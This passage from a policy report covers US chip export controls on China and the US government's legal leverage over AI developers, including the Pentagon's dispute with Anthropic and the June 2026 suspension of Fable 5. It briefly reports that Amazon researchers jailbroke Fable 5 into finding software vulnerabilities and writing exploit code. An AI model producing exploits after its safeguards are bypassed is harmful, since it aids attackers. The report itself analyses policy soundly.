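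TPP leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. The H20 moves 4 terabytes of data a second to and from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* says the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at running models. The 2023 thresholds therefore blocked the H100, which was good for training, but allowed the H20, which was better at serving users.

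TPP can also overstate how much faster a new generation of chips is for training when the chips add a shorter number format. Nvidia's GB300 can do 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 60,000, nearly four times the H200's. But most developers still trained with 8-bit or longer numbers in 2025, and at 8 bits the GB300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as the H200.

### Four years of changing rules

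The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment bound for China (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*). At first a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. So Nvidia sold China the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data more slowly.

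In October 2023, after the loophole had been open for about a year, the Commerce Department closed it by dropping the connection test and adding one for performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tightened the equipment rules at the same time.

The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 applied to chips as well as model weights. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), it required a licence to export the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Most other countries got a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration dropped the rule before most of it applied, arguing that the quotas would insult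 friendly governments and hold back American companies.

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that even the H20 now needed a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration reversed the decision. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, and they later banned its import.

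President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), officials now review such sales case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The rule applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, so the H200 qualifies and the GB300 does not. Exporters have to certify that the sales will not make American customers wait longer for chips, and that China and Macau will get no more than half as many chips as American customers have received. An American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States.

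The government also takes 25% of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the testing requirement brings the chips into the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, so the government charges a 25% import tariff on them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule.

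The Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, according to House committee records cited in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of American export controls, told Congress that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then Beijing was doing much of the blocking. In August it began admitting Nvidia's H200 chips under its own licences, but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

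Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of these chips and related products in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Even at $11,500 each, the Institute for Progress' price for the much weaker H20, 600,000 chips would cost $6.9 billion, nearly three times Nvidia's sales to China that quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the revenue or the 600,000 figure is too high.

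The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers rented computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s or 200 GB300s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the end user is American-owned and the exporter files monthly reports.

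In early December 2026, Nvidia's best chips were off limits to China, the H200 was legal with a licence but no longer shipping, and renting chips abroad on a large scale needed permission. American policy had changed direction several times in two years. This shows the government can change the rules quickly, but companies and allies can't plan around rules that may not last.

### Evidence that the controls bind

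China has much less computing power than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China about 15%. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and Chinese owners have good reason to hide theirs, so China's true share may be higher, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

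Chinese factories have not filled the gap left by export controls. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though some outside estimates were higher. The Institute for Progress put China's output of AI chips at 1% to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026. It forecast that if China got no American chips, legal or smuggled, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. With unlimited H200 sales, that advantage could shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The Institute argued against selling the chips, and its forecast assumes that the controls on chipmaking equipment hold. If China solves its manufacturing problems sooner than expected, the American advantage could be much smaller.

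Huawei's chips are also harder to use than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Institute for Progress says that Huawei's chip software is prone to faults, and that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on the chips after the authorities made the company work with Huawei. Huawei itself doesn't plan to have a chip that matches the H200 before the end of 2027.

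Chinese developers say much the same. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20%. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research.

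People who are behind have a reason to blame their equipment, and these statements may also be meant to win state support. But DeepSeek's comment is harder to dismiss because it appears in a technical report and concerns a specific weakness.

The strongest evidence against a working chokepoint is an old rental price. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that small Chinese cloud companies were renting out servers with eight Nvidia A100s, an older restricted chip, for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States. If the controls had made these chips scarce, renting them should have cost more in China. The price suggests that China was not short of A100s two years into the controls, but it doesn't show whether anyone there could rent the newest chips in the large clusters a frontier model needs.

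### Smuggled and rented chips

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because there are no public records of smuggling. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia made about 2.5 million H100s and H200s that year, so the median is less than 6% of that output. But if the 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s or similar, they had almost as much processing performance as the million H20s that Nvidia made in 2024 for legal sale in China.

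Prosecutors have caught some chip smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Convictions show that the government can punish smuggling, but they are little evidence of how much gets through. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips were sold in China in the three months after the H20 ban in the spring of 2025.

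Some buyers don't need smugglers because they have a licence. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a New York Times investigation into New Matrix, an approved buyer of H200s whose listed address was an empty building. The company's owners had ties to an investment firm already under American restrictions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. If these reports are right, officials could have blocked the sales but chose not to look closely.

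Renting chips abroad was easier and usually legal. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a data centre there. The engineers planned to bring the finished model home, and no restricted chip entered China.

The new limit would cover a project of that size if the data centre owner knew who was behind it, since 300 servers normally hold 2,400 chips. It would also cover the 2,048 H800s, totalling about 32 million TPP, that DeepSeek used to train V3. A company could stay below the threshold by renting 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites, but it couldn't lawfully use them together for one training run, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share a workload. The rule's weak point is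 that a data centre may not know who is renting its chips. A Chinese company can rent through a shell company in Singapore, and the data centre may have little incentive to ask who owns it.

Nvidia set its own limit shortly before the rule, telling data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* notes that Nvidia's top-of-the-range B300 chips had nevertheless turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. The limit also allows Chinese customers up to 49%, and 49% of a large data centre can be enough to train a strong model.

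### Doing more with fewer chips

DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model, released in December 2024, which led many people to conclude that chip controls had failed. GPT-4's final run had cost about $41 million almost two years earlier. According to DeepSeek's report, the $5.6 million represents 2.788 million hours of H800 time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers only the final training run, and excludes earlier research, failed experiments, staff and the cost of buying the chips.

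The final run was still impressively cheap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the normal fall in prices. Amodei leads a competitor and supports the controls, but his comparison is fair because the models are of similar ability. V3 is also weak evidence against the current controls, since it was trained on chips that Nvidia could sell to China only because of the loophole in the first rule.

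Efficiency matters more over several years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,250 in two years. A control on large clusters therefore delays a given ability more than it prevents it.

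Better methods also help the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish the access effect, which makes an existing ability cheaper to reach, from the performance effect, which increases the ability that the same budget buys. A company with ten times as many chips can apply the same new method to a bigger model, so efficiency alone doesn't erase its lead.

The halving time also gives a rough estimate of how long the lead should last. With a tenth of the leader's training compute and no other help, a follower would catch up with the leader's current model after about 27 months of algorithmic progress. Chinese developers are catching up much faster than that. They may have concentrated their scarce chips on a few training runs, making the compute gap per model smaller than the gap between the two countries' total compute. They can also copy published methods and distil American models. The more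 these factors explain the faster catch-up, the less we can infer from a small performance gap about whether the chip controls work.

Distributed training could also weaken the controls by removing the need for one large cluster. Training normally requires chips to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps before combining results, so ordinary internet connections are enough. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines in several countries. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 operations, several hundred times less than GPT-4, so distributed training at that scale doesn't threaten the chokepoint at the frontier. Larger distributed runs would be harder to spot, as Sastry and colleagues warned, but would still need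 as many chips as training in a single cluster.

### How far Chinese models trail

The best Chinese models are open-weight, so the lag Epoch AI measured for open models is largely the gap between China and the United States. American and British government testers have since examined particular Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about seven months before the assessment.

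UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. AISI warned against generalising from this finding, which concerns one kind of skill.

A later result from the two institutes shows why the warning is sensible. They tested how far Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could get in turning 41 real vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but couldn't complete the hardest stages and trailed the leading American models by a wide margin (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Those American models averaged 76.2%. A Chinese model can therefore be months behind on a broad set of cyber tasks and much further behind on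 the hardest ones.

A gap of a few months looks small next to a 20-fold or greater advantage in new chips. Sceptics of the controls can reasonably say that denying China so much compute has gained very little time. Supporters can answer that nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, and that Chinese companies might have drawn level or taken the lead. They can also point out that compute determines how many people can use a model as well as how good it is. Lin's complaint about customers using up his team's chips suggests that a shortage of compute is limiting how many users Chinese companies can serve.

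### A rival abroad and a company at home

Even if the controls had completely stopped Chinese frontier AI, that wouldn't show that Washington could stop OpenAI. An American developer can buy any number of GB300s for use in the United States without an export licence. Its chips are already in its own data centres or an American cloud company's, and no export rule requires it to switch them off.

The controls show that the US government can make a very rich private company give up sales, because Nvidia stopped selling the H20 when officials told it to. But that order concerned chip sales to foreign customers. To halt a training run in Texas, the government would need to order the developer to stop or order a cloud company to stop serving it, and export law does not obviously provide a legal basis for either order.

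A government could use the same physical chokepoint at home if it had that legal basis. A developer cut off by its cloud provider would struggle to find tens of thousands of chips elsewhere, and would probably need the same few suppliers to replace them. This is a stronger position than Washington has over China, where developers can use domestic chips, smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad. It has not yet been tested against a leading American developer. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments have some of the same physical power, since American companies could not get new chips of the present quality without ASML and TSMC. Neither government has shown any sign of wanting to use that power against them.

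### Checking where chips are and who uses them

The Institute for Progress wants the Commerce Department to encourage chipmakers to add location tracking to exported chips. In one method, a trusted server sends a coded challenge to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A chip in Beijing would take at least about 45 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has extracted its key.

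The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Nvidia has opposed mandatory tracking, but by the end of that year it had developed optional location software. Chinese officials cited the American proposals when they questioned Nvidia about the H20, so tracking could give Chinese buyers another reason to prefer Huawei. Tracking would also not cover chips already sold without the feature, and it could not show whether a Chinese company was using a chip located lawfully in Malaysia.

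To do that, officials need information from cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train large models. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. A data centre that won't provide the information counts as a warning sign. These records could help Washington see who is renting large amounts of compute abroad, but they would not cover American developers using American data centres.

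### What would show that the chokepoint holds

The best test of the export controls may be about to begin. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, and foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies need licences by mid-February 2027. If both restrictions last, Chinese developers will have to rely on the foreign chips they already have, domestic production, smuggling and smaller rental contracts. If the gap between the best Chinese and American models then widens over two or more generations, the controls will look effective.

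The gap could also widen because American companies got better at preventing distillation or keeping their methods secret. Evidence of a chip shortage in China would help distinguish these explanations. If the controls are limiting supply, renting a large cluster of modern chips should cost much more in China than elsewhere, and developers there should be postponing training runs or limiting how much customers can use their models. Prices like those of 2024 would be evidence that plenty of chips were still getting through.

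The clearest evidence that export controls had failed would be a Chinese model that matched the current American frontier and was trained from scratch on a large cluster of chips made in China without newly imported restricted equipment. A model that matched last year's frontier would be much weaker evidence, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time, so China could build one even if the controls were working.

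## Whether a government can stop or command a private AI company

To stop a company from training a model in the United States, the US government needs legal power over the company, because controls on chip exports don't let it do that. In February 2026 the government threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models on the military's terms, then blacklisted the company when it refused. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models. Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in court but obeyed the June order within hours.

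### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president make a company accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before anyone else's. The president can also direct scarce materials and services to particular uses, and demand information about an industry. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, though the prison term might deter its executives.

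The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman tried to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court stopped him because Congress had not given him that power. A president who tried to take over an AI company by executive order would face the same precedent.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Act only to demand information. Developers of models above the order's compute threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their model weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. Companies began sending reports in early 2024. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule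 when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The scheme gave officials no power to halt a training run, and it lasted barely a year. The Cairo Review argues that it made it normal for the government to treat frontier models as more than private property, and that may be right.

Using the Act to get a model on the government's terms would be harder. Under Commerce Department rules, a company can reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. An AI company could argue that a model without its usual restrictions is a different product. If the restriction is only a contract clause, the government could reasonably reply that the company can supply the same model without the clause. But if the company has trained the model to refuse certain tasks, its engineers would have to retrain it, whereas the Act was designed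 to move orders up a factory's queue. The government threatened to use the Act this way in February 2026 but did not carry out the threat.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Defense Department cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for the military's version of Claude were looser than the commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

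In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

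The Pentagon objected mainly that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officers could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That would work badly during a battle. Anthropic replied that it had never tried to limit particular operations, and it had no technical means of enforcing its terms on military systems.

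On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

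Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The General Services Administration, which buys software for much of the government, suspended Claude immediately. Other agencies followed, including the Treasury and the State Department.

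The formal supply-chain designation is dated 3 March. In a four-page memo supporting it, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations and complained that the company was increasingly hostile in the press. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge Hegseth's two designations in separate courts because he had made them under different statutes. In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) said that one fell under a military procurement law and the other under a law covering federal procurement more generally.

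| | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | General procurement law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Left the designation in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Latest position | Ruling against the government in effect | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

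Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers had already conceded in court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Defense Department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

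Congress wrote the military procurement law to protect sensitive systems from sabotage by an adversary. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage a model once the military had installed it, because the company could not see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. But she rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using the company's products. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

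The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces in part. In September the majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military thought it was entitled to perform. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in their defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

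Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a company that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of danger the law was meant to cover, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts partly considered different dangers. Lin asked whether Anthropic could tamper with a model the military already had, while the appeals court worried about how Anthropic might design Claude in future. The second fear is more realistic, because Anthropic decides what its next model will refuse to do. But every other AI developer does the same, so on this reasoning a government could blacklist almost any of them. On 13 October, Anthropic made a broader version of this objection when it asked the full court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*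 quotes Anthropic's complaint that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

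The dispute shows that the government can quickly stop buying from an AI company, but it is weaker evidence that losing government business will make a large developer give in. The $200 million agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. Hegseth's ban on dealings with military contractors was a much bigger threat. Anthropic estimated that the ban and the other measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin blocked the ban after 27 days, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have held out against it for a year.

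The government still wanted Anthropic's models. By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly using Mythos, the company's powerful hacking model, while the Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic was too risky to trust.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and block the answers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small number of organisations working on defensive cybersecurity.

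Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

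The order restricted access by nationality, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered a French engineer in Ohio but not an American in Paris. Many requests also reach Claude through other companies' software, so Anthropic may know which company sent a prompt but not which employee wrote it. National Law Review noted that these customers might have to stop their own foreign staff and contractors from using the models, even indirectly through automated tools. Wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be cautious. It kept its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, running.

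| Date in 2026 | What happened | Evidence besides Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Fable 5 was publicly available |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sent its order, and Anthropic shut off both models | A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter |
| 26 June | The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again | Press reports of a letter from the Commerce Secretary |
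| 30 June | The government lifted the controls | The Commerce Secretary confirmed it |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide | Customers could use it again |

The government has not published the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports the official's confirmation, and Bove (2026) cites a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the end of the controls. Anthropic is the source for the order's exact wording, the time it arrived and most of what outsiders know about the jailbreak, and the company had obvious reasons to play down the danger.

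By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the government's concern, and officials described their evidence only orally. The company later tested other models and said that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single piece of attack code. If these results are right, shutting down Fable 5 kept very little from hackers, though officials may have known something they couldn't share. The Cairo Review discusses whether Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos's capabilities, but doubts this was the main reason for the order.

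Anthropic could offer its models again after 18 days of negotiation. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but that also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Lutnick dropped the licence requirement in exchange for promises to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity.

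Anthropic also announced that it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and provide computing power for their research. Not all of this resulted from the order, since Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years. But the new classifier was a direct response to the jailbreak report, so the government got a change to the product as well as a delay.

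### The likely legal basis

According to Just Security, the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, often as a first step towards a public rule. If so, Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access to Fable 5 and didn't have one, but the government had not formally banned the model.

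An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, without a judge's approval. But there are reasons to doubt that this one would have survived a serious challenge. Just Security describes the power as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, while the reported concern was a method of finding software vulnerabilities. A hacking tool can do enormous damage, for example to a power grid, but the government would have to justify putting it in the same category as a nuclear or biological weapon. It may have made a better argument in the letter, which is unpublished.

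It's also unclear whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export, since the department had usually not treated remote access as one. Even the deemed-export rule exempts permanent residents, but Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national" and mentioned no such exemption.

The breadth of the order was also new. Letters about chips have usually concerned particular customers, often in China, but this order covered all foreigners everywhere. It applied to the models of one company, Anthropic, which was already suing the government for retaliation. Just Security reports speculation that officials were targeting the company, but the quick settlement and the government's continued interest in Mythos suggest that some officials had ordinary security concerns.

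A lawsuit against the Fable order would have been harder than the one against the Pentagon, because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the ordinary law on reviewing federal agencies, under which Anthropic won part of its case before Lin. The company could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or went beyond the department's legal powers. But it had needed 27 days to get an injunction against the Pentagon's ban, and the Fable order lasted only 18. The government can therefore achieve a lot with a legally doubtful order before any court rules on it.

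### Amazon and the other cloud companies

Amazon had several conflicting interests in Fable 5. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, sells access to Claude through its cloud business and makes competing models. Anthropic says only that the government "became aware" of the Amazon researchers' report. The Cairo Review cites public reporting that Amazon's cloud business took the matter to senior officials, and suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI.

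Cloud companies host the models, have security researchers who can test them, and can detect some kinds of misuse, so a government that knows little about a new model can learn a good deal from them. If the developer refused to shut down a model, the government could also order cloud companies to stop hosting it, and there are only a few large ones to approach. Anthropic offers its models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An order to one of those three would not have been enough to stop Fable 5, but orders to all three would have removed much of Anthropic's business.

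A cloud company may report a competitor's weakness and keep quiet about a flaw in its own product. Clear standards would reduce this danger. After the shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. They proposed to score how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. A government could use the same scale to explain why it had stopped one company's model but not another's.

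### The voluntary track

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process in which developers could give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. Testing would take place under classified and confidential conditions. The order rejected any licence requirement. The Cairo Review describes the result as "state access without formal state control".

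Anthropic worked with the US government and the British AI Security Institute in the weeks before Fable 5's launch. Anthropic says these and other testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. The US government still stopped the model three days after release, so voluntary testing does not guarantee that a model will stay available. Testing may also be less voluntary than it sounds. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access to advanced models. A company is free to refuse, but it knows that the Commerce Department can stop a model by sending a letter.

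In late September, six companies signed a one-page White House accord on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal checks, an outside auditor and reviews by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

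On 4 October the president created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Emil Michael among its other leaders. The force is meant to work with Anthropic, which Michael called a hostile party in March.

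The Force held its first meeting in mid-October. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity, as well as who controls the models and who is accountable for them. The Force has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play in regulating AI. If the count began when the president created the Force, that period would end in early February 2027.

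On 3 December members of the Force met the six companies to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date.

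These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in February whether a company has an auditor. But the companies hire the auditors and choose the board members, and the accord gives the government no right to stop a release if the auditor finds a problem. To do that, officials would again need a law like the one behind the Fable order. National Law Review reports that the Justice Department has also set up its own task force to coordinate AI investigations and lawsuits and to act as its main contact with the Force.

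### Binding powers in Europe and the American states

The European Union has put into law the kind of power that Washington improvised in June. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the revenue rate Anthropic had reached by May, 3% would be about $1.4 billion.

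The Commission therefore has a clearer legal basis than the Commerce Department had in June, and developers know the rules in advance. But the Commission controls access to the European market, so an American company could withdraw a model from Europe and continue to train it and sell it elsewhere. A model that a company keeps for its own use in California may not come under the Act.

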